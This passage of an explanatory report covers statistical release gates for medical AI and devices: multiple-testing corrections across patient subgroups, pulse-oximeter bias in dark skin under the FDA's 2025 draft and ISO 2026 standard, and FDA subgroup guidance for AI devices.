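The intersection-union proof covers only the claim that every slice clears 80%. If the gate blocks the program, the developer may still want to say which slices passed, and each of those is a separate claim that could be false. If true sensitivity were exactly 80% in all twelve slices, the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

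Suppose each slice has 82 positives and the program misses between 4 and 12 of them. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing that many misses or fewer if true sensitivity were 80%.

| Rank | Misses | p-value | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
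| 5 | 7 | 0.0040 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.0101 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.0101 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.0228 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.0228 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0458 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.0836 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.1394 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The program found 90% of all the positives, and ten slices pass at 5%, but the last two fail and the gate blocks it.

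The Bonferroni method tests every slice at 5% ÷ 12, or 0.42%. The chance of at least one false claim can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% however correlated the results are. In the example, five slices pass. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* shows that the method is stricter than necessary when results are highly correlated.

The Holm procedure starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 5% ÷ 12. If that slice passes, the next p-value is compared with 5% ÷ 11, then 5% ÷ 10, and so on until a slice fails. The limits can loosen because once one claim is correctly established, at most eleven others can be false. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never identifies fewer slices, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a list like this. Here Holm also identifies five, because the sixth p-value is just above its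 limit.

False-discovery-rate control gives a weaker guarantee: it limits the average share of false claims among all the claims made over repeated tests. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the slices from smallest to largest p-value, finds the last one whose p-value is at most its rank × 5% ÷ 12, and selects that slice and all those before it. Here it selects nine slices. This helps in deciding which groups to investigate first, but it is less suited to a release decision because a low average share of false claims does not protect the patients in a wrongly selected slice.

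Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix inaccurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combined Benjamini–Hochberg with four tests to flag which of 26 groups, averaging 38 cases each, exceeded a tolerance. Two of the tests produced far too many false flags at these group sizes.

A developer also needs evidence to call a slice inadequate. The slice's upper confidence bound must be below 80%, again with a correction if there are several such claims. The slice with 12 misses had an observed sensitivity of 85%, which is too uncertain to rule out 80% but does not suggest that the program falls below it. Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, therefore use three verdicts: validated, violation detected and unresolved. They warn that small groups often stay unresolved.

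*ProxyGuard* tests stand-in datasets for research, but its design also fits a developer choosing between several candidate models. Suppose five inadequate models are tested against the twelve-slice gate and the developer will release any that passes. Each model has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes could approach 25%. Mahato and Dhungana apply the intersection-union test within each candidate, taking the largest of its p-values, and then apply Holm's correction across the candidates. With this method, the developer only has to correct for five models rather than 60 slice results.

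The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of slices, and twelve slices make 66 pairs. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical AI, warns that correcting for so many tests can hide real differences, and recommends comparing each group with the patients outside it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does the same and applies a Bonferroni correction to the results.

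### When several tests measure one quality

Each slice in the worked gate is a separate requirement. When developers run several tests that measure the same quality, a good model may not need to pass them all. Pollanen works out how many passes a gate should require.

The model starts with 1,000 bad candidates and 10 good ones. A bad candidate passes any one test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time. The target is for 99% of released candidates to be good. With eight independent tests and a pass-all rule, a bad candidate is released with probability 0.3⁸ and a good one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. On average, the gate releases 0.07 bad candidates and 6.6 good ones, so just over 99% are good, which meets the target.

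But a flaw that escapes one test tends to escape similar tests. Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test,

√ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

and the candidate passes if the score is above a cut-off. The random number θ is the same for one candidate across all tests, and ε is new each time. For a bad candidate, θ reflects how well its flaw hides from the whole set. The correlation ρ determines how much of the score is shared. Raising it leaves the error rates of individual tests unchanged but makes each additional test less informative.

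| Correlation ρ | Tests needed under a pass-all rule | Good models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

An "r of k" rule, which requires r passes out of k tests, can keep more good models than a rule that requires passing every test. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the 99% target and keeps nearly every good model, while requiring all 20 keeps 36%. Correlation between the tests removes most of this advantage. At ρ = 0.3, no rule with 40 or fewer tests meets the target. With 80 tests, only the pass-all rule meets it, and it keeps 28% of good models.

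Pollanen also considers a team with 500 candidates, ten of them good, and twelve tests. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, a pass-all rule releases 0.4 bad models on average, and 94% of releases are good. If ρ is 0.4, it releases 4.3 bad models on average, and only 62% of releases are good. A team that has not measured the correlation can't tell how much protection its tests provide. Measuring it requires models already known to be good or bad, and few teams have many of these. One of Pollanen's designs would need about 221,000 known-bad models to certify the 99% target directly with exact bounds.

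These figures are all calculated from assumed error rates and assumed pools in which bad models far outnumber good ones (49 to one for the team with 500 candidates, and 100 to one elsewhere). The mix matters a great deal, since a team with mostly good candidates would need fewer tests. A more robust result is that, under a pass-all rule, the share of good models kept falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

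An r of k rule does not suit the twelve slices, and Pollanen warns against using one to waive individually mandatory requirements. With 82 positives per slice, requiring only eleven passes would raise the good program's chance of release from 7% to 29%. But with 176 per slice, a program with 90% sensitivity in eleven slices would be released 83% of the time even if it missed every case in the twelfth.

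### Ways to lower the price

The simplest way to reduce the number of patients needed is to name fewer slices in advance. By the normal approximation, a gate on the three age bands alone would need 121 positives in each for an 80% chance of release, or 3,630 patients in total instead of 19,800. Most of the reduction comes from having fewer slices to fill. But merged slices can hide a weak group behind a good average, so the list should keep the groups in which failure is likely and dangerous, such as patients without a drain in the chest X-ray example. A developer who chooses the slices after seeing the results is most likely to drop the weak ones.

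Thresholds can also differ between slices according to how much harm an error would do, which is similar to how Korevaar and colleagues reason about whole tests. If missing a case matters less in some slices, a threshold of 75% there would reduce the requirement from 165 positives to 80. Where a miss is especially dangerous, a threshold of 85% would raise the requirement to 590. Only a difference in harm justifies a different threshold. Lowering the threshold for a group because it is hard to recruit would give its members weaker protection for the developer's convenience.

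Rare slices need targeted recruitment. If a slice makes up 2% of patients and 10% of them have the disease, a random sample would need 88,000 people to include 176 positives from that slice. Recruiting only from the group would take 1,760. The developer can reduce this number further by searching hospital archives for known cases, but these may be more severe than the cases seen in ordinary use, a drawback that enrichment also had in the IDx-DR trial. The developer also has to reweight the slices before reporting an overall average, because the test sample no longer matches the patient population. Of all these measures, targeted recruitment reduces protection the least, provided the recruited patients resemble those in ordinary use.

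Hierarchical testing puts the slices in order of importance. In the fixed-sequence method, the developer tests them one at a time at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple testing because a false claim can occur only if the first inadequate slice in the order passes its own test. The method doesn't help with a pass-all gate, where any failure blocks deployment regardless of the order. It can help when the developer wants to name individual slices that pass, but an early failure rules out every later slice. In an FDA example, the first test has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, so the second doesn't count. With 82 positives in each of the twelve slices, the developer would name 3.8 slices on average with this method, compared with 5.0 with Bonferroni.

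Gatekeeping is a more useful form of hierarchy here. The developer might require four critical slices to pass before release, then use Holm on the other eight to decide which claims to put on the label. Both stages can use the full 5%, because the second takes place only if the first succeeds. With 82 positives per slice, the good program's chance of release would rise from 7% to 42%. The other eight slices could no longer block release, so this is appropriate only if the program is safe to release with some of them unresolved.

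### Releasing the system only where it passed

A developer can also release the program for the slices that passed and withhold it from the rest. Because this means making a claim about each slice, the usual advice would be to correct for testing all twelve. Niehaus and colleagues question that advice, because a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for women needs evidence about women, and a result in men doesn't bear on the decision. On this view, each slice is a separate decision with its own 5% error rate. They add that a regulator that tried to limit the chance of any error across all its decisions would almost never approve anything.

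Their argument is persuasive when a hospital would have tested each group separately anyway. It is weaker when one developer tests twelve groups and sells the program for whichever ones pass. A program at the threshold in every group would have a 46% chance of reaching the market for at least one of them. In that case, a correction is the safer choice.

The Hochberg procedure combines a pass-all gate with a restricted fallback. It uses the same limits as Holm but starts with the largest p-value. If that one is within 5%, every slice passes and the developer releases the program to everyone, as under the original gate. Otherwise the procedure compares the second largest with 2.5%, the third largest with 1.7%, and so on, until one is within its limit. That slice and all those with smaller p-values pass. In the worked example, the same five slices pass as under Holm. According to the FDA guidance,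 Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some positively correlated ones, but can exceed its error rate when tests are negatively correlated. The tests in the worked gate are independent because no patient is in two slices.

Other methods search for the groups in which a treatment or program works instead of starting with a fixed list, and their guarantees differ in strength. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023) assumes that expected results improve steadily with features such as age or a blood measurement, and limits the chance that any part of the selected region is below the threshold. *Chiseling* (2025) guarantees only the average over the selected region, so a weak group inside it could go unnoticed. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (2025) considers an intermediate guarantee, that a stated share of the selected patients are above the threshold, and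 calls for clearer guidance on how many patients such methods need. *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) suggests that this number can be large, because in its theory the selected region approaches the best possible one more slowly as the number of features grows.

Restricted release also tends to exclude small groups even when the program works well for them. With a true sensitivity of 90%, a slice with 40 positives passes at 5% only 42% of the time, compared with 98% for a slice with 176. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) finds a similar effect for gaps between groups, with its method detecting the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and 95% when it had 120. It recommends treating an undetected gap in a small group as unresolved, then collecting more data, combining groups or setting policy without relying on significance alone. A developer using restricted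 release should therefore state which groups it excluded for poor performance and which it excluded because the test was too small, and should keep recruiting from the latter.

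## Pulse oximeters: from two dark-skinned volunteers to a bound for every skin-tone group

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Hospitals use it to decide who needs oxygen, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many people used one at home to decide when to seek help. Some devices read slightly too high in people with dark skin, which can hide dangerously low oxygen.

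The FDA's 2013 guidance allowed a manufacturer to test a pulse oximeter on ten healthy volunteers, only two of whom needed to have dark skin. A draft replacement from January 2025 recommends at least 150 volunteers. It also sets limits on the overall error and on the gap between skin-tone groups, and the confidence bound has to fall within each limit.

### How skin pigment can raise the reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it is holding oxygen. An oximeter shines both kinds of light through the finger. Each heartbeat pushes in fresh arterial blood, so the device can largely exclude skin, bone and veins by using only the part of the absorption that rises and falls with the pulse. It divides the red part by the infrared part and uses a calibration curve to convert this ratio into an estimate of oxygen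 saturation, called SpO2. The reference value, SaO2, comes from a laboratory analysis of arterial blood.

*Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) explains why melanin, the main skin pigment, may affect readings even though it doesn't pulse and so should cancel out. The device's red LED emits a range of wavelengths that can span more than 80 nanometres. Melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood has a longer average wavelength than the device is calibrated for. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much less at longer red wavelengths, and this weaker absorption makes the oxygen reading too high. The error grows as oxygen falls, because the blood then contains more of this haemoglobin.

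The team tested the idea with nail polish that filters light in a similar way. The polish made a standard oximeter read too high on an artificial finger, but did not affect a laser device, whose light has almost a single wavelength. In 18 volunteers, the variance of the error was about 5.5 for each of two standard oximeters and 3.5 for the laser device. The study was small, and several of its authors work for Zynex, which is developing the laser device. Other specialists see no consensus on how skin affects the readings, or on why only some devices seem to be affected.

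### What Arms averages over

The standard error measure is the accuracy root mean square, or Arms. The tester takes n pairs of readings, squares the difference in each pair, averages the squares and takes the square root:

Arms = √(Σ(SpO2 − SaO2)² ÷ n).

Arms combines the readings of all volunteers at all oxygen levels. It also combines bias, the average difference between SpO2 and SaO2, with scatter, the random variation around that average. Because Arms² = bias² + scatter², a small bias barely changes Arms when the scatter is large.

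Suppose a device has a scatter of 2 points and no bias, so its Arms is 2.0%. If it reads 1.5 points too high for the quarter of volunteers with the darkest skin, its Arms rises only to 2.1%. But for a dark-skinned patient whose true saturation is 91%, the chance of a reading above 94% rises from 7% to 23%.

### The harm behind a small bias

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, cites laboratory evidence going back to a 2005 study by Bickler and colleagues. This evidence suggests that some oximeters differ in accuracy between light and dark skin, especially at low saturations. The problem drew wide attention in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a study of hidden hypoxaemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter fails to reveal. They found it about three times as often in Black intensive-care patients as in white ones, according to *Pulse Oximeter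 Regulation in the USA* by Eydelman, who directs the FDA office responsible for these devices.

Race is only a rough guide to skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour directly in 903 patients in English intensive-care units. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied to COVID patients at home, and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

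That small difference had a large effect on diagnosis. The health service had told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. These misses were at least 2.3 times as common for dark skin on every model, and 7.1 times as common on one. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. Arms showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, so a gate on Arms would not have revealed the problem.

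These patients were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers may have made the bias worse than it would be at home. The study also didn't test the oximeters that hospitals normally use. Martin and colleagues cite two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each, both of which relied on subjective judgements of skin tone. One found more bias in darker skin, and the other found no effect.

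### Two volunteers out of ten

The 2013 guidance recommended testing at least ten healthy adults while lowering their oxygen under controlled conditions. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, had to be "darkly pigmented", a term the guidance did not define. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet Global Health commission, concludes that such tests were too small to detect differences due to skin colour.

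A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each volunteer's errors are averaged over several readings, and these averages have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With two dark-skinned and eight lighter-skinned volunteers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the gap would be about 2.2 points above the observed gap. Even if both groups had the same measured average error, the test could not rule out a true gap of 1.5 points.

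Arms gave little protection either. If the eight lighter-skinned volunteers had an Arms of 2% and the other two had an Arms of 5.4%, the overall Arms would still be only 3%.

The guidance was not binding, and few manufacturers gave any public sign of following it. Kadija Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 FDA clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Their findings appeared in the medical journal JAMA, and Sleep Review gives the counts:

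| Period | Summaries | With at least one term |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25.0%) |

Summaries can leave out details, so a manufacturer may have tested people with darker skin even if its summary has none of these terms. A mention doesn't prove that the testing was adequate, and many summaries described volunteers only as "dark" or "light". For three-quarters of the devices cleared since 2016, a hospital could not tell from the summary whether the test had included anyone with dark skin.

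### What the January 2025 draft recommends

The draft keeps the laboratory method, in which healthy adults breathe less oxygen so that their saturation falls in steps towards 70%. It changes who takes part and what counts as a pass.

The study should include at least 150 volunteers, none of whom helped the manufacturer calibrate the device. Staff match each volunteer's forehead to one of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale, then sort the volunteers into groups of shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Each group should contain at least 25% of the volunteers (38 out of 150), and at least 40% of each group should be men and at least 40% women.

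Staff also use an instrument to measure the skin's lightness and yellowness, which together give the individual typology angle (ITA). Higher angles mean lighter skin. At least half of the darkest group should have a forehead ITA of −50° or below. Staff take a second measurement where the sensor touches the skin.

The study should produce at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings, averaging 20 to 24 per volunteer. At least 30% of the pairs should fall in each of three saturation ranges (70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100%), so that easy readings at high saturation cannot dominate the result. The analysis should account for every volunteer and every pair, including failed or missing readings, whereas the main IDx-DR analysis left out patients without usable results.

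**Success criteria.** A device should meet all three:

1. Arms is below 3% across all volunteers.
2. The largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups is below 3.5 points when SaO2 is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
3. The difference in bias across a 100-point change in ITA at the sensor is within the same two limits.

For each criterion, the whole two-sided 95% confidence interval must satisfy the limit, which is equivalent to a one-sided test with a 2.5% error rate. The gate uses upper bounds because larger errors are worse, whereas the sensitivity gates used lower bounds.

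The draft recommends at least 80% power for each criterion. As with the twelve slices, the chance of passing all of them is usually lower. The three criteria contain five limits, and a device with an 80% chance of meeting each limit would meet all five 33% of the time if the results were independent. The real figure is probably higher because the results come from the same volunteers.

### A device that passes on point estimates and fails on the bound

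Suppose a manufacturer tests 60 people in the lightest skin-tone group, 50 in the middle and 40 in the darkest. The largest gaps are between the lightest and darkest groups.

| Measure | Limit | Observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | 3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gap at SaO2 of 70–85% | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Gap at SaO2 above 85% | 1.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

All three observed values are within their limits, so a gate on point estimates would pass the device. The last upper bound is over the limit, so the draft's gate would stop it. If personal averages again have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of that gap is

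√(1.2² ÷ 60 + 1.2² ÷ 40) = 0.245,

and the upper bound is 1.1 + 1.96 × 0.245 = 1.58 points. The other two bounds assume a standard deviation of 2 points for personal averages at low saturation, and of 5 for each person's mean squared error.

The calculation counts people instead of readings, just as the main IDx-DR trial counted patients instead of eyes. Suppose each person gave ten readings in the upper range, and single readings had a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst who treated all the readings as independent would get an upper bound of 1.35 points and pass the device.

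If the mix of groups and the observed gap of 1.1 points stayed the same, the upper bound would fall to the limit with about 216 volunteers. If 1.1 points were the true gap, the manufacturer would need about 440 volunteers for an 80% chance of passing this comparison. A device with a true gap of 0.8 points would have about the same chance with 150 volunteers.

### Why a gap limit needs an accuracy limit beside it

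A limit on the gap between groups does not limit the error within any group. An oximeter that read five points too high for everyone would have no gap, yet it would show 93% for a patient whose true saturation was 88%. It would meet the second and third criteria but fail the first, because a constant error of five points makes Arms at least 5%.

A manufacturer can also meet a gap limit with a change that helps nobody. If a device reads accurately for light skin and two points too high for dark skin, the manufacturer could meet the 1.5-point limit by adding a point to every reading for light skin. Dark-skinned patients would be no safer, and doctors would miss more hypoxaemia in light-skinned patients. An overall Arms limit discourages this only if the extra error pushes Arms past 3%.

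The draft's combination still has a weakness because the gap limits apply only to average error. Suppose a device has no bias in any group, but its scatter is 2 points in the two lighter groups and 3.5 in the darkest, which makes up a quarter of the volunteers. The gap in average error is zero and the overall Arms is 2.5%, so the device could pass. But Arms is 3.5% in the darkest group, so those patients would get many more misleading readings.

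An Arms limit for each group would catch this, and the draft already recommends enough volunteers to apply one. With 38 people in the darkest group and the same assumption about squared errors as above, an observed Arms of 2.5% would have an upper bound of about 2.8%. The limit would set a minimum standard of accuracy for each group, and the gap limits could remain.

### Are the limits too strict or too loose?

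Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie and colleagues welcomed the draft in JAMA Network but raised several objections, which Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reproduces. They expect many devices that passed with an observed Arms of 2.5% to 3% to fail once the upper bound has to be below 3%. The change is larger for ear-clip and reflectance sensors, which previously had a limit of 3.5%.

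Under the assumptions in the worked example, an observed Arms of 2.5% has an upper bound of 3.1% with ten volunteers and 2.7% with 150. A larger study therefore lets a reasonably accurate device pass, but a device with an observed Arms close to 3% would still fail.

Martin and colleagues think the gap limits may be too loose. A difference of 1.5 points across 100 points of ITA is at the upper end of what they found, and the devices they studied missed far more hypoxaemia in people with darker skin. The confidence bound makes the limit stricter. In the worked example, the observed gap would have to be about 1.0 point or less to pass, and a device with a true gap of 1.5 points would pass only 2.5% of the time. But a device with a true gap of half a point would nearly always pass, and that gap could still noticeably raise the number of missed cases among patients near a treatment cut-off.

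Lipnick and colleagues also point out that the gap limits rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. It would be better for the FDA to start with the rate of missed hypoxaemia that doctors are willing to accept in each group, then work back to a limit on bias and scatter.

### The cost of 150 volunteers

Few laboratories can run these studies. Lipnick and colleagues warn that only one or two manufacturers may be able to do so soon, which could shrink the market, raise prices and slow innovation. Manufacturers might also test new models first and leave hospitals to replace equipment that still works. The stricter gate could cause harm if it left fewer patients with access to an oximeter.

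They propose an adaptive design, in which the number of volunteers depends on the results so far. The draft already allows this, but they want it to state a minimum number. If personal averages vary as much as in the worked example, a device with no true gap between two groups would need only about 12 people in each for an 80% chance of meeting the 1.5-point limit. Covering all three groups and both saturation ranges would take more people, but a very good device might still need far fewer than 150. The manufacturer would have to set the stopping rules in advance.

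### Healthy volunteers and warm hands

Laboratory volunteers have better circulation than many patients, and manufacturers often warm the volunteers' hands to strengthen the signal. Lipnick and colleagues cite data suggesting that warming could hide differences between skin tones. The draft recommends reporting the range of pulse strength among the volunteers but doesn't prohibit warming. Lipnick and colleagues call that omission a major missed opportunity.

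Results in patients can be worse. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters on 100 patients and found Arms values of 2.91%, 3.36% and 3.61%. Two of the three exceeded the 3% limit even on the point estimate.

But tests in patients cannot simply replace laboratory tests, because doctors treat low oxygen when they find it, leaving few readings in the range where errors are most dangerous. In Martin and colleagues' study, only 3% of blood samples had a saturation below 88%. Lipnick and colleagues therefore suggest making laboratory conditions more like those in patients. For example, a manufacturer could test some volunteers with cool hands and treat weak circulation as another subgroup.

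### Which measure of skin colour

The Monk scale relies on someone's judgement to choose the shade, and that person may work for the manufacturer. Only half of the darkest group has to meet the ITA cut-off, so a study could satisfy the draft with 12.5% of its volunteers, or 19 out of 150, measured as dark-skinned. Lipnick and colleagues want ITA cut-offs for all three groups.

The third success criterion partly addresses this objection, because it uses the measured colour at the sensor and doesn't depend on how staff sorted the volunteers. But it reduces the relationship between skin colour and bias to a single difference per 100 points. Martin and colleagues found that bias did not change linearly with ITA. If a device's bias rose sharply only in the darkest skin, a straight line fitted to its results would understate the bias for people with that skin. The results by Monk group could reveal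 some of this bias if the darkest group included enough of those people.

ITA also varies with where on the body staff measure it, and no method is an accepted gold standard. The draft's use of two measures is therefore a reasonable precaution.

### The 2026 standard and the first Nell-EQ clearances

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced its oximeter standard in April 2026 with ISO 80601-2-61:2026, part of *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). The previous edition relied on Arms alone, allowed as few as ten participants and, according to Martin and colleagues, had no requirements on skin tone. The new edition requires more participants and a more even spread of skin pigmentation, and it lowers the maximum Arms. Manufacturers must also determine "differential bias", which is how much each participant's average error depends on a factor such as skin colour.

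A 2025 draft of the standard set a minimum of 24 participants, including six from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the lightest, according to Pologe and colleagues. That is far fewer than the FDA's 150. If personal averages vary as in the worked example, comparing six people with six gives an upper bound about 1.5 points above the observed gap. A study of that size could measure the gap, but would have trouble showing that it was below 1.5 points unless it also used the other participants.

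The FDA's draft guidance tells manufacturers to follow the 2017 edition. ISO withdrew that edition on 10 April 2026, according to the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, so the FDA will have to decide how its final guidance fits the new edition.

In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance of an oximeter system with a new processor, Nell-EQ, designed to perform more consistently across skin tones. Medtronic (2026) had published results in January from three laboratory studies with 71 volunteers, of whom 32 were in the lightest Monk group, 19 in the middle and 20 in the darkest. Arms ranged from 1.33% to 1.69% depending on the sensor, with upper bounds of 1.48% to 1.93%. These results are strong evidence that the system meets the draft's first criterion, and they show that an accurate device can meet the bound with far fewer than 150 volunteers.

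The January results don't include the gaps in bias between groups, so they don't show whether the system meets the other two criteria. A low overall Arms doesn't show that the gaps are small. With the same mix of volunteers, a device that read 0.9 points too high in the darkest group and 0.6 points too low in the lightest would have a gap of 1.5 points. If its scatter was 1.6 points, its overall Arms would be only about 1.7%.

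The FDA also cleared a portable monitor containing Nell-EQ on 1 May. Its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)* (2026), gives an Arms within 2.0% and states that the device met its accuracy specifications across skin-tone groups, but refers readers to the product's labelling for the bias results. This is more than was disclosed for the earlier version of the monitor, which did not report skin-tone bias. However, a buyer comparing public summaries still cannot see the number that the gap limits apply to.

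MedTech Dive expects the clearance to help Medtronic compete with Masimo, its main rival. If large companies are the first to meet the new expectations, the worry about a shrinking market will become more pressing.

The FDA has not yet finalized its draft guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency put the oximeter guidance on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The agency plans to publish documents on that list only if resources permit. The final version would still be a recommendation, so a manufacturer could propose a different way to show that its device works.

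## AI medical devices at the FDA: what is asked about subgroups and what is reported

The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters limits the performance gaps between skin-tone groups, but its general draft guidance for AI devices sets no such limits. The general guidance recommends that companies analyse subgroups and report confidence intervals. If a company makes a specific claim about a subgroup, that subgroup should also pass a statistical test. Otherwise, FDA reviewers judge whether weak performance in a subgroup should block the device's authorisation.

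### Three routes to the market

Companies can bring a medical device to the US market in three main ways. Premarket approval is the strictest and covers devices that could cause serious injury or illness. The De Novo route, which IDx-DR took, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. For the 510(k) route, a company must show "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on the market. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared through July 2023, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 took De Novo and three had premarket approval.

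Under substantial equivalence, the threshold for a new device depends partly on its predicate's performance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that this lets gaps in the evidence pass from one generation of devices to the next. Small losses could also add up, with sensitivity falling by ten points over five generations if each new device were two points less sensitive than its predicate. If a predicate's maker never published results for older patients, a competitor has no public figure to match for that group.

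### What the draft guidance asks for

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, warns that good results in some subgroups "may mask lower performance in other subgroups" when a company evaluates only the total population. AI is especially prone to this because a model can learn spurious correlates, like the chest drains in the X-ray study. For example, if patients from different ethnic groups tend to come from different hospitals, the model may respond to features that identify the hospital.

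The FDA wants companies to plan their subgroup analyses before the test. The subgroups should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, hospital, equipment and sometimes the user's skill. If a device performs poorly in a subgroup, the FDA may narrow the range of patients it is intended for. The agency adds that telling users about a serious weakness in a subgroup may not be enough to control the risk.

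The draft discusses confidence intervals in several places:

| Part of the draft | Confidence intervals | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of the device | Two-sided 95% interval, which the company can compare with a goal set in advance | A plan for the analysis, but no required level |
| Labelling for users | For every performance estimate | Results for important subgroups |
| List of contents for the public summary | A description of statistical confidence and uncertainty | Demographic make-up of the data, but not results |
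| Example of a public summary | For every result | Results by race, age, equipment and hospital |

For the main result, the FDA says a company can show that the lower confidence limit exceeds a performance goal, which is the kind of gate IDx-DR had to pass. The FDA says relying on the point estimate is "not generally acceptable".

The draft doesn't require every subgroup to meet a threshold. If a company claims that its device works well in people over 75, that result should be statistically significant and the study should include enough people in that age group. Without such a claim, the study only needs "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, and the draft doesn't define "reasonable". A company can therefore avoid the stricter test by making no claim about a subgroup, even though doctors will use the device on those patients. A company that has no demographic data can instead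 explain why it has none and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

The guidance is still a draft in late 2026, and even the final version will consist of recommendations. Taylor reports that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Test sites and discarded cases

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. One test site is usually too few, and the FDA says at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". Testing at three sites can reveal a serious failure at one of them, but three are too few to estimate how much performance varies between hospitals, just as a few templates were too few for the cluster bootstrap.

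The draft's appendix on performance testing also warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs. In its example, two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs and may appear more accurate only because it has discarded the hard cases. The FDA recommends reporting how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong. The worst-case analysis in the IDx-DR trial left out rejected cases.

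### The FDA's example summary

The draft includes a fictitious 510(k) summary for a program that looks for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle, in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The test used records from 25,000 patients at five US health systems, and 5,000 of them had the disease. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval had to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct.

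The program found 4,200 of the 5,000 cases and raised 3,400 false alarms. Its sensitivity was 84%, with a lower limit of 82.9%, and its positive predictive value was 55.3%, with a lower limit of 54.1%. The program therefore passed on both measures.

The example gives sensitivity for each racial group but leaves blanks for the confidence intervals, which real companies should fill in. The table below gives lower limits estimated by the exact method, assuming 20% of each group has the disease. The last column shows how often a program with a true sensitivity of 84% in every group would clear 75% in that group.

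| Group | Estimated patients with disease | Sensitivity | Estimated lower limit | Chance of clearing 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% | over 99% |
| Black or African American | 680 | 82.9% | 80% | over 99% |
| Asian | 315 | 83.9% | 79% | 98% |
| Two or more races | 150 | 84.1% | 77% | 72% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 65 | 81.6% | 70% | 39% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 15 | 83.6% | under 60% | 7% |

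All six groups have point estimates above 75%, but the two smallest have lower confidence limits below it. In a group with only 15 cases, the program would have to find every one to pass. If all six lower limits had to exceed 75%, the program would pass only about 2% of the time, even though it works equally well for everyone. Without the two smallest groups, it would pass 70% of the time.

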